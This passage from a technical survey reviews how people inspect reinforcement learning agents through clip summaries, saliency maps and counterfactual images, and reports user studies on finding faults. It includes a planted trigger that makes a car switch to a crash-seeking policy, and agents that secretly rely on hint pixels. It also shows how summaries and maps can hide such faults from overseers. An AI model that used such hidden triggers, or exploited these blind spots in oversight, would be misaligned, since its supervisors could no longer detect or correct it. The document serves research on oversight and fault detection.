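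Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. The experimenters told them all four aims in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. The experimenters also supplied a fixed set of initial demonstrations that left one aim unclear, so participants were adding demonstrations to fix a fault they had not caused. Everyone tried three conditions. In one, the robot named the unclear aim, always correctly. In another, it first showed what it would do with its current reward. In the third, it only asked for more demonstrations.

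The learned reward improved only when the robot named the aim. On a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible results, the gain was 0.021, compared with losses of 0.016 after watching the robot and 0.018 with no guidance. But in the explanation condition, the program also knew which aim the person had been asked to think about, and it gave that aim more weight when it learned from the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Knowing which aim the person had been asked to think about seems to have contributed at least as much to the benefit as the person's own knowledge of the reward.

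The explanation changed what people did. Most said they had concentrated on the aim the robot named, and their demonstrations varied more on the others. After watching the robot instead, they often picked the wrong aim, though they knew all four and had just seen the faulty reward in action. They found the explanation no less tiring to work with. Five of the twelve preferred it, and five preferred watching the robot, some because it gave them a concrete movement to correct.

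## Summaries made of selected behaviour

The natural way to check an agent is to watch it, but it may act for thousands of steps, most of which look alike. A *policy summary* is a short selection of situations or clips chosen to convey how the agent behaves. It does not explain the agent's actions. The viewer has to infer from a minute or two of video what the agent would do in other situations, so the program's choice of clips matters a great deal.

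### Why a few random clips mislead

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway. A clip of this drive shows almost nothing about what the car does when another car swerves into its lane. Random sampling picks situations about as often as they occur, so it may rarely pick those in which a mistake has serious consequences.

Showing people only the start of an agent's play can mislead them about how good it is. Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty Mechanical Turk workers who had not trained the agents watched clips of two at a time and chose one to play for them, with a small bonus for choosing the better one. Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when workers compared the least and most trained agents, which should have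 been the easiest pair to tell apart. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and participants often described it as reckless.

### The gap between the best and the worst action

HIGHLIGHTS is a program that looks for moments when the choice of action matters. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

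The dog on the grid can show how this works. As before, each step costs 1, stepping on green costs a further 5, and reaching yellow earns 10. Consider three states:

- On open ground, the dog is six steps from the yellow cell, and both up and right bring it closer.
- Beside one green cell, everything is the same except that the cell to the left is green.
- In a corridor, the yellow cell is three steps straight up, with green cells on both sides.

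| State | Up | Right | Left | Down | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Beside one green cell | 4 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 7 | 2.25 |
| Corridor | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

On open ground, a wrong move wastes at most two steps, so HIGHLIGHTS would drop that state first. It rates the other two states equally, even though the dog has two equally good moves and only one to avoid when it is beside the single green cell.

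The program runs the agent through a number of games, 50 in the experiments, and calculates the importance of every state the agent reaches. It keeps the five most important moments, each as a 40-step clip so that the viewer can see what led up to it. After picking a moment, it waits 50 steps before considering another so that the clips do not overlap.

HIGHLIGHTS can still produce five clips of nearly the same thing. Suppose the summary has room for only two clips, and the program has chosen a corridor with a gap of 7 and some open ground with a gap of 2. It then comes across another corridor, with a gap of 6. Plain HIGHLIGHTS replaces the open ground, because 6 is more than 2. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV first finds the chosen clip most like the new one and compares only those two. Since 6 is less than 7, it rejects the new corridor and keeps the open ground.

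Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) developed a closely related idea in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state *critical* if acting at random there would be much worse than taking the best action, measured by the gap between the best Q-value and the average. The corridor clearly ranks first by this measure. In a second version, a state is critical when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This version needs no Q-values, so it could be used on an agent trained with COACH, which learns only a policy. But some policies concentrate their probability this way in every state, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs to act as randomly as possible wherever this reduced reward only slightly.

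Each of these formulas has weaknesses. Amir and Amir point out that the worst action is a poor basis for comparison when there are many actions, because an agent might never consider it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which combines clips with a breakdown of the expected reward, instead uses the gap between the best and second-best action. That gap is 2 in the corridor and 0 in the other two states. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that a large gap often marks an obvious choice. In a miniature Pac-Man, the best-minus-worst rule picked moments when Pac-Man was right next to food, but viewers hardly need to be shown that eating it is far better than turning away.

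### Choosing an agent and describing it

In Amir and Amir's first experiment, participants' odds of choosing the better agent were about twelve times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better still when participants compared the two weaker agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart, but it made no clear difference for the other two pairs. Participants often mentioned that its summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching Pac-Man.

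People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they had chosen. On one pair in the first experiment, they did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their answers. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it has left out.

Choosing the better player is easier than saying what a player is trying to do. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested people on both tasks, using deep neural networks trained on different rewards. One Pac-Man agent learned from the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of situations the agent was likely to meet. Half of each group saw the video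 overlaid with a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's decision.

People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. When no saliency maps were shown, they were also better at picking the stronger agent. The maps made no statistically significant difference, though people who saw both tended to write better descriptions of the strategies. Most participants never mentioned using the maps, and one could not tell whether an agent that looked around the whole board was better than one that concentrated on a small area. Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of situations mattered more than the maps. They add that researchers studying single decisions also have to choose which decisions to show, and that this choice may affect their results more than they have realised.

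### Knowing when to take over

Someone who supervises an agent has to judge it one situation at a time. Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. The policy trained for 10,000 rounds crashed about once every 700 steps, and the one trained for 3,000 rounds crashed about once every 640 steps. Despite these similar crash rates, the second policy failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle.

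Sixty people saw both policies, either in ten critical states, in random states or in one minute of continuous driving, depending on their group. They said how likely they would be to take control in a series of new situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. This is evidence of better *trust calibration*, the match between how far a person relies on an agent and how good it is. But this group was also less likely than the other two to take over from either policy, so seeing critical states increased trust in the worse policy too. In the questionnaire, this group also leaned towards the better policy, but the difference was statistically significant only for how far they agreed with each policy's critical states.

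### Showing an agent's weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) asked in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* whether clips could show where an agent needs help. They selected situations that were common or rare, situations in which the agent nearly always took the same action or varied its action, and situations that the agent valued more highly or less highly than any that could come next. They also made clips that followed the agent from a situation it valued less to one it valued more.

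The tests of these summaries used three agents playing Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump on logs to cross a river. One agent was well tuned. Another could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious. The third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200, and never reached the far side. The analysis covered 77 people from Mechanical Turk, who believed they were watching human players.

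No method of selecting clips worked for every agent. Sequeira and Gervasio compared where people thought each agent spent its time with where it actually did, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1. For the overcautious agent, people's answers were off by 0.70 after they saw clips of its most favourable situations, but by only 0.04 after clips in which it was uncertain. For the well-tuned agent, the answers were off by 0.09 after the favourable clips and 0.37 after the uncertain ones. A mix of common and rare situations gave people a good idea of where both agents needed practice. A summary containing one clip of every kind worked badly and left people least confident, perhaps because the clips were too varied to give a clear impression of the agent.

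Of the three agents, the one that feared water is the closest to an agent with a badly trained reward, and no summary conveyed its problem. People thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was getting onto the logs. This result is hard to interpret, however, because Sequeira and Gervasio measured the need for practice by where an agent died. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so anyone who correctly answered "the river" would have moved the group's score further from the supposed truth.

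### Faults that the agent's own values hide

The main weakness of HIGHLIGHTS and of critical states is that they select clips using the agent's own numbers. Suppose the dog has never learned that green is bad, so green cells don't lower its Q-values. In the corridor, a step to either side now seems to add only a two-step detour. The four Q-values become 7, 5, 5 and 5, and the gap falls from 7 to 2. Beside the single green cell the gap also falls to 2, the same as on open ground. The program therefore no longer favours clips of the dog near green cells, which are the clips that could show the trainer this fault.

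Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important. They suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would help if the agents did not all have the same fault.

A viewer could in principle notice what is missing from a summary, and should be alarmed if a car's critical states include no red lights. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 people and the game Pong. They assembled sets of critical states by hand, so that each contained at most one kind of error, and told a control group only that the policy won 95% of its games. When a clip showed the paddle making the wrong move, people's trust fell sharply. When the set left out an important kind of state, trust did not fall significantly, and people were only slightly more inclined to take control. Pong is simple, and participants may have assumed that the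 policy could handle the missing case.

A summary seems best at exposing an agent that strongly prefers a wrong action, since the viewer can see it take that action. An agent that rates its actions about equally when the choice matters is harder to catch. Choosing clips by how often situations occur, as Sequeira and Gervasio did for some of theirs, avoids relying on Q-values but may bring back a lot of uneventful footage.

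*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarises an agent's habits in text, without using Q-values or clips. The program records 50 episodes, turns every observation and action into a sentence, and gives the sentences to a language model, which writes the summary. It repeats this ten times and keeps a summary that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. For an agent that had to dodge moving balls, the summary included a weakness: the agent behaved inconsistently when obstacles were close together.

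The summaries largely agreed with those of six experts. In a user study, people preferred them to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents at least as well with them. The environments were small grid worlds, in which a fixed set of rules could describe everything in view. If those rules left out the colour of the cells, the language model couldn't report that a dog walks over green ones. It also can't describe situations that never came up in the 50 episodes.

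### Steering the agent into unfamiliar states

Some faults never show up in ordinary play, however well a program chooses the clips. In CoinRun, for example, every ordinary level ends with the agent at the coin. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) therefore changes what the agent does before recording it. The agent acts normally until a random moment, when a second policy, used only to explore, takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves it somewhere it would not usually go. The original policy then takes back control, and the clip shows how it copes.

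Moving the agent to a state by ordinary moves guarantees that the state is reachable. The program could instead place the agent directly in a random state, but many such states could never occur.

Frost and colleagues tested summaries made of short clips, using an agent that had always started in the top-left room of a small grid world. Participants from Mechanical Turk watched ten clips and then judged the agent when it started in the top-right room, where it did badly. One group saw random clips and another saw clips with critical states, all starting in the top-left room. The third group saw the agent after it had been steered elsewhere. Participants had to pick out the agent's real behaviour from three videos and predict whether it would reach the goal. The steered clips gave better results on one of these two tasks.

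That is a modest gain under favourable conditions, because the researchers programmed the exploring policy by hand to visit all reachable states about equally. In a larger environment, the policy would have to learn to explore. The method also can't reach states that the training environment rules out. The agent in CoinRun can't move the coin, so steering would probably not have exposed its real goal unless someone had changed the level.

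### Letting the user ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose clips by filling in a form that describes the behaviour they want to see. In the highway version, the form has menus for the lanes in which a clip starts and ends, the car's position relative to other cars, and what should change or stay the same along the way. For example, a user could ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4.

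The system has a library of recordings in which a program has labelled every frame with the facts that hold there, such as "lane 1" or "behind". It translates the form into a formula of temporal logic, a language for describing how facts change over time:

$$(\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge X(\text{behind}\; U\; \text{lane 4})$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $X$ means "from the next frame", and $U$ means "until". The system turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels frame by frame and signals when it finds a match. A reversed copy then reads the labels backwards to find where the match began. The user sees only the form and the clips.

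Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use the form. Forty people took part, and the analysis excluded two who had rushed. Participants matched forms with videos and descriptions, choosing from four answers each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the conditions on what happened in between. The results show that people could understand the queries, but not yet that they could use them to find a fault.

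In the second study, Amitai and colleagues built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, a different policy controlled it and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV interface with 40 clips in order of importance. The students had not trained the agent, and they knew it had a fault.

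After a practice task with another agent, everyone watched the same two videos of the faulty car and suggested possible triggers. Only two of the eight ASQ-IT users named the exact trigger, alone or among other guesses, compared with four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The ASQ-IT users also scored lower on average, 1.0 compared with 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 3. The groups are too small to tell whether this was chance. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the tools may have influenced the guesses, since some ASQ-IT users had more complicated ideas, for example about speed, while HIGHLIGHTS users stayed close to examples they had already seen.

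Both groups then used their tools to check their ideas. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the trigger was being in lane 2 and above a car at the same time. This user asked for clips with both conditions and saw the car lose control, then asked for clips with only one of them and ruled out the alternatives. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. The average scores were 1.88 for ASQ-IT and 1.4 for HIGHLIGHTS.

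Three HIGHLIGHTS users replaced the right answer with a vaguer one. They could not request the clips that would have settled the question. The importance rule also tended to select moments just before a crash, which did not always include the trigger. But the scoring exaggerates the change in both directions. Listing the exact trigger among several guesses earned 2 points at first, while the final answer could earn only 0, 1 or 3, so anyone who started on 2 had to gain or lose points.

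The result is encouraging for a trainer who already suspects a problem, but it is weak evidence because the study had only thirteen people and one planted fault. ASQ-IT doesn't need the agent's Q-values, but users have to think of what to ask, and they can only ask about what the menus cover. An expert has to decide in advance which facts the system can label, so a user who suspects that speed is the trigger can't ask about it if there is no menu for speed. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for an overview and then moving on to queries.

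### Demonstrations arranged as lessons

These methods all leave viewers to draw the right conclusion from the clips. A teacher would order the examples and check whether the student had understood. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) builds on a teaching method by Lee, Simmons and Admoni that does both. People watch a few demonstrations, then predict the robot's path in a new situation. If they are wrong, they see the correct path next to their own.

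The method treats each demonstration as a clue about the reward. If the dog takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid a green cell, then stepping on green must cost at least as much as two steps. A detour of four extra steps raises that minimum to 4. If the dog walks straight across when the detour would take six extra steps, green can cost no more than 6. In general, a demonstrated path has to earn at least as much as any alternative the learner might have expected:

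$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{alternative}}) \geq 0$$

Here $\mu$ counts what happens along a path, such as steps taken and green cells crossed, and $\mathbf{w}$ contains the reward for each. The program keeps many guesses about what the learner believes $\mathbf{w}$ to be. After each demonstration, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit what the demonstration showed. After each test, it corrects the guesses using the learner's answers. It can then choose examples, starting with easy ones, that rule out likely misunderstandings. According to Narayan, earlier studies by Lee and colleagues found that gradually increasing the difficulty and giving feedback on tests both helped people predict a robot's actions.

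Narayan added a technique from mathematics teaching, in which students explain and correct a wrong answer. In one task, a taxi had to deliver a package and avoid mud. The wrong answers came from the most common mistakes of earlier participants, such as driving through mud when a two-step detour would have been better. One group had to say what was wrong with such a path before giving their own. A second group explained their own predictions, and a control group only made predictions. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and were tested on the same situations. Thirty came back for another test a day or so later.

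The results did not support any of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot, how much they remembered, how helpful they found the tests or how tiring they found the task. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test while the control group got slightly worse, but this could easily be due to chance. Five of the thirteen people who had only explained their own predictions did not return, which makes the comparison even less reliable. People who explained their answers in terms of costs and rewards tended to do better than those who tried to copy what they had seen, but that may only mean that better students reason this way.

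The lessons also assume that the robot is right. When a learner predicts a different path, the program marks it as a mistake and shows the robot's path as the correction. That is reasonable for a stranger who has to work beside the robot, but if the learner trained the robot, the disagreement could mean that it has learned the wrong thing. The correction would then teach the trainer to expect the fault instead of reporting it.

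## Showing which inputs drove a decision

A clip can show a paddle moving to meet a ball without showing whether the agent was reacting to the ball. Saliency maps, like those laid over some of the Pac-Man clips, are one way to show what the agent was reacting to. Another is a *counterfactual state*, an altered image in which the agent would have acted differently.

### Blurring one patch at a time

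Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a saliency map by damaging the image a little at a time. The program blurs one small patch of the current frame, feeds the result to the policy network and records how much the output changes. Then it restores the patch and moves on to the next. The blurred frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is highest at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it, so the blurred copy shows through only in the patch. A grey square would be simpler, but it would add edges and colours that might themselves change the output.

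The network gives each action $a$ a score $\ell_a$ and then turns the scores into probabilities. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\ell_a(I) - \ell_a(I')\big)^2$$

Suppose the scores for left, right and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.2 and 0.5. The saliency of the ball is then 0.52. If blurring some background changes only the score for right, from 1.0 to 1.1, the saliency there is 0.005. The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels and the program blurs around every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes 256 blurred frames.

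Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to examine agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had already cleared and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Separating the chosen action from the others

Adding up the changes over all actions can make a patch look important because it affects actions the agent did not take, or because it affects every action equally. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which a program traps two black pieces with a bishop. Removing the white queen makes White's position much worse whatever the move, so earlier methods mark the queen as important, although it has no part in the trap.

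Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts from the Q-values. It gives each action a share, $e^{Q}$ divided by the sum of $e^{Q}$ over all actions, and measures how far the chosen action's share falls when a piece is removed. This fall is $\Delta p$. It then looks at the other actions alone and measures how much their shares have shifted relative to each other, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence, $D$, which is 0 if nothing has shifted. The saliency combines the two:

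$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, and the program plays the first, which has a share of 0.67.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | New share of the chosen move | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Knight | 1, 2, 1 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 3, 2, 4 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

SARFA no longer highlights the queen, and it highlights the pawn more faintly. The pawn matters only because removing it improves a move the program did not play.

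Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty fairly strong players. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with a SARFA map, 41% with maps made by Greydanus's method and 25% with maps from another earlier method, so a poor map was worse than none. But the program's moves in these puzzles were correct, and a good map worked as a hint to the solution. The players did not have to judge whether the program was at fault.

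### Finding a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues did test whether people could spot a fault. They trained agents to predict a strong player's moves in Atari games, and added a few pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the player's move, so the agents could succeed by reading this hint. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. Both kinds played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

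Thirty-one students, who had not trained the agents, watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. They said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos again with saliency maps and answered again. The number who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, and the number who chose the agent that relied on the hint fell from 15 to 8. With the maps, about two thirds of the students recognised that this agent mainly used the hint pixels.

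Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so some of the gain could have come from a second look. The answers about the hint pixels make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. The fault also suited the method well, because the hint sat in one place, away from the game, where nothing should have mattered to the agent. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 people did not pick the right agent.

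### Changing the game to test the story

Most people who use saliency maps also draw conclusions about what the agent has learned. For example, they see a bright area around a gap in the Breakout wall and conclude that the agent has learned to aim at gaps, where the ball can get behind the bricks and score quickly. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

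They proposed a way to test such claims. The researcher first writes the claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. The researcher then changes the game, using a version of the Atari games in which a program can move any object. This produces a frame the game could draw, unlike a frame with a blurred patch. The change should leave the supposed reason for the behaviour intact. If the agent has learned to recognise gaps, a gap should stay salient when it moves to another part of the wall.

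When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways or reflected them, the bright area on the saliency map faded or changed shape, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. The saliency depended on where the gap in the bricks was.

Their other two cases came from Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which might mean that the agent used the score to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected different amounts of reward under each change, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly differed. The map correctly marked the score as important but didn't show how it affected the agent. In the last case, measurements showed almost no relationship between how close enemies were and how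 salient they were, although people had thought enemies became more salient as they approached. Moving the enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but can't confirm them. The maps may have been accurate even if the agent wasn't aiming at the gap, because an agent that had merely memorised one part of the Breakout wall would produce the same maps. Their Breakout test also compared maps with each other, not with the agent's behaviour. Checking whether the agent still sent the ball towards the gap after it was moved would have tested the aiming explanation more directly, much as moving the coin did for the CoinRun agents. They also examined only one trained agent per game.

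### Checking the maps themselves

A map's faithfulness to the network is a separate question, and a program can test it without any people. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran two such tests on five methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using 1,000 frames from each of four games.

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A faithful map should change a great deal, because this removes what the network learned. The blurring method did relatively badly because its maps depended much less on the output layer than those of a similar, older method that covers up patches of the frame. The researchers then proposed a fix. The other test starts with a completely obscured frame and uncovers about 1% at a time, beginning with the pixels the map rates highest. If the map is right, the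 agent's output for its original action should recover quickly.

The results of this second test differed considerably depending on whether the researchers measured the action's full Q-value or only its advantage. A map that shows well why the agent expects a high reward can therefore be a poor guide to why it chose one action, such as turning left, over another.

In a more recent reply to Atrey and colleagues, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues accept the criticism and try to make the maps measurable. They add up the saliency that falls on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and repeat this throughout training. Since the inputs never change, any change in the totals must come from the network. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the analysis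 with other saliency methods, and check the results against behaviour, for example by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout.

In this way they found that a reward had encouraged an unintended strategy in a version of Pong, and that a simulated human body relied too much on a redundant sense. A trainer would want to know about both faults. But the method can only count objects that someone has labelled in advance. The results were also interpreted by researchers, so it is unknown whether a trainer could interpret them.

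### Generating an image in which the agent acts differently

A saliency map shows where a change to the input would affect the agent's decision, but not what change would make it act differently. A counterfactual state shows such a change, for example that the agent moved left but would have moved right if a particular enemy had not been there.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) produces such images with several extra networks, trained on frames from the agent's own play. An encoder compresses each frame into 16 numbers. A second network learns to predict the agent's action from those numbers, while the encoder learns to make this impossible. As a result, the numbers describe the scene without the details that the choice of action depends on. A generator then learns to redraw the frame from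 the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it has to infer the missing details from the probabilities.

To explain a decision, the program picks a different action $a'$ and looks for a small change in the agent's internal state that would make $a'$ likely. If $z_0$ is a compressed version of the agent's actual internal state and $\pi(z,a')$ is the probability of $a'$ in state $z$, the program looks for

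$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \|z - z_0\|^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z,a')\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. The program computes the new action probabilities from $z^*$ and passes them to the generator along with the original 16 numbers. The generator then produces a picture of nearly the same scene, altered to suit the new action.

### The agent that could not see its own ship

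Olson and colleagues tested the images on Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. They trained one normal agent and one that could not see the strip of the screen containing its own ship. The two scored about equally well. They had tried hiding other things, but people could easily notice an agent that saw only half the screen or no bullets, and an agent that could not see the aliens never learned to play well.

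Sixty people took part, in two groups of thirty. None were experts in machine learning, and none had trained the agents. Everyone played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. After a tutorial, they went through 20 screenshots, ten per agent, each with an altered image and a picture highlighting the differences. For every screenshot, they ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the original questions again.

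One group saw generated images, and the other saw the closest real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had taken a different action.

| Images shown | Picked the faulty agent after the videos | Picked it after the images | Named the exact fault after the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the exact fault after watching only the videos, and guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The drop from 63% to 47% could be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper reports that the real frames significantly helped people identify the faulty agent, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Real frames often differed from the original in many ways, such as having far more aliens, and people found them confusing.

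The videos always came first, so the rise from 57% to 90% compares the same people before and after. The second group did the same exercise with the same chart and did not improve, so the improvement came from the generated images and not just from extra time or practice.

The task was still much easier than a trainer's. Participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty and that its fault was one of four kinds of blindness. The researchers had also doubled one setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its images easier to see. Someone who has just trained an agent has no fault-free version to compare it with and doesn't know whether it has a fault.

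### Images that did not change the action

An image is a counterfactual only if the agent would act differently on seeing it. The training described above does not test this. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested it in *GANterfactual-RL* by feeding the generated images back to the agents. For the same two Space Invaders agents, the images led to the intended action only 18% and 17% of the time.

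So most of the images that had helped people find the fault were not true counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that they helped because the method is good at leaving unchanged whatever doesn't affect the agent's action. In the faulty agent's images, the ship never moved while other things did, so people could work out that the agent was ignoring the ship without learning anything reliable about what would make it act differently.

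GANterfactual-RL sorts frames by the action the agent chooses in each and trains a network to turn frames from one group into frames from another, as image software turns horses into zebras. Training favors images that look real, belong to the intended group, and contain enough for the network to recover the original. Depending on the agent, 46% to 70% of the generated images led it to choose the intended action. That is much better, but for the agent with the lowest rate, more than half of the images were still wrong. Such images can also be strange. Saulières points to a Ms. Pac-Man image, made with Olson's method, that is meant to explain why the agent would go left but doesn't contain Ms. Pac-Man.

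Huber and colleagues also tested people on a harder task than finding a blind spot. They trained three Pac-Man agents on different rewards: the normal score, power pills only, and staying alive. People on Mechanical Turk, who had not trained the agents, saw five important moments for each one and named the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Out of three possible points, the 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8, the 28 who saw images made with Olson's method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw images made with Huber's method averaged 1.65. The difference between Huber's method and no counterfactuals was statistically significant, but it may be slightly inflated. Each group started with 30 people, and some could be excluded for never looking at a counterfactual, which could not apply to the control group.

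Participants then chose which agent should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of image helped them choose. Huber and colleagues think that choosing well takes knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. An agent that takes risks to eat ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, though many people assume that longer survival means a higher score. Participants were no more satisfied with the new images than with no explanation, and significantly less satisfied with the older ones.

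### Counterfactuals that an agent could reach

Editing a few pixels in a picture of the game can make a large change, such as removing a wall that the agent may have no way to remove itself. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) therefore searches for a short series of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the agent would choose the action in question. It prefers series that the agent would be likely to follow and that still work when chance events intervene.

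A user study compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on a small grid where an agent must shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. The analysis covered 121 people recruited online, who had not trained the agents. After studying ten examples per agent, the RACCER group correctly predicted 76% of the agent's actions in new situations, against 71% for the GANterfactual-RL group. The difference was statistically significant, but GANterfactual-RL was designed for images and gave the intended action only 58% of the time on this grid. The study had no group without explanations. When asked which of two agents would finish at lower cost or more quickly, the RACCER group was right 53% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%; guessing would give 50%.

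*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from a failure, such as a car crash, and searches for changes to the last few actions that would have prevented it, whereas RACCER looks ahead from the present state. ACTER keeps only changes that avoid the crash in a replay, and favors those that alter few actions, alter recent ones, and still work if the other cars behave differently. It found at least one way to avoid the crash in 89% of 247 cases.

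Sixty people recruited online took part in the test, and again none had trained the agent. They studied ten crashes with explanations. One group saw which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Everyone then looked at nine new crashes without explanations.

The group with full explanations found the action to change in 42.6% of cases, and the other group in 42.2%. They chose an alternative that prevented the crash in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases, respectively. Seeing what the car should have done made no measurable difference, even to people's ability to say what it should do. Yet people who saw the full explanations rated them as more useful and said they were more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this worrying, because such people may rely on an agent they don't understand.

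### Why the ship was easier than the crash

The planted hint and the invisible ship were faults that each involved a single visible object and affected the agent throughout the game. A method that marks or alters objects can show such a fault directly, and every further example shows the same fault again. The driving study used an ordinary trained agent with no planted fault. It still crashed sometimes, possibly for a different reason each time, so ten explained crashes may have taught people little about the next one.

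Gajcin and Dusparic think the longer chain of events was the problem, since their participants had to connect several actions and situations with an outcome. This is plausible, but the tests also differed. Olson's participants judged the same two agents whose explanations they had just studied, whereas the driving participants had to explain new crashes unaided. A trainer using ACTER would normally have the explanation for the crash in front of them. The study shows that participants did not learn a general skill from the examples, and learning one is harder than reading an explanation of one failure.

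The results also depend on what the comparison group saw. In the driving study, the control group received half of the explanation, including the part that pointed to the decisive moment. If it had seen only the crashes, both kinds of explanation might have looked useful, or neither might have. Olson's second group received a much weaker alternative, which makes the generated images look better by comparison.

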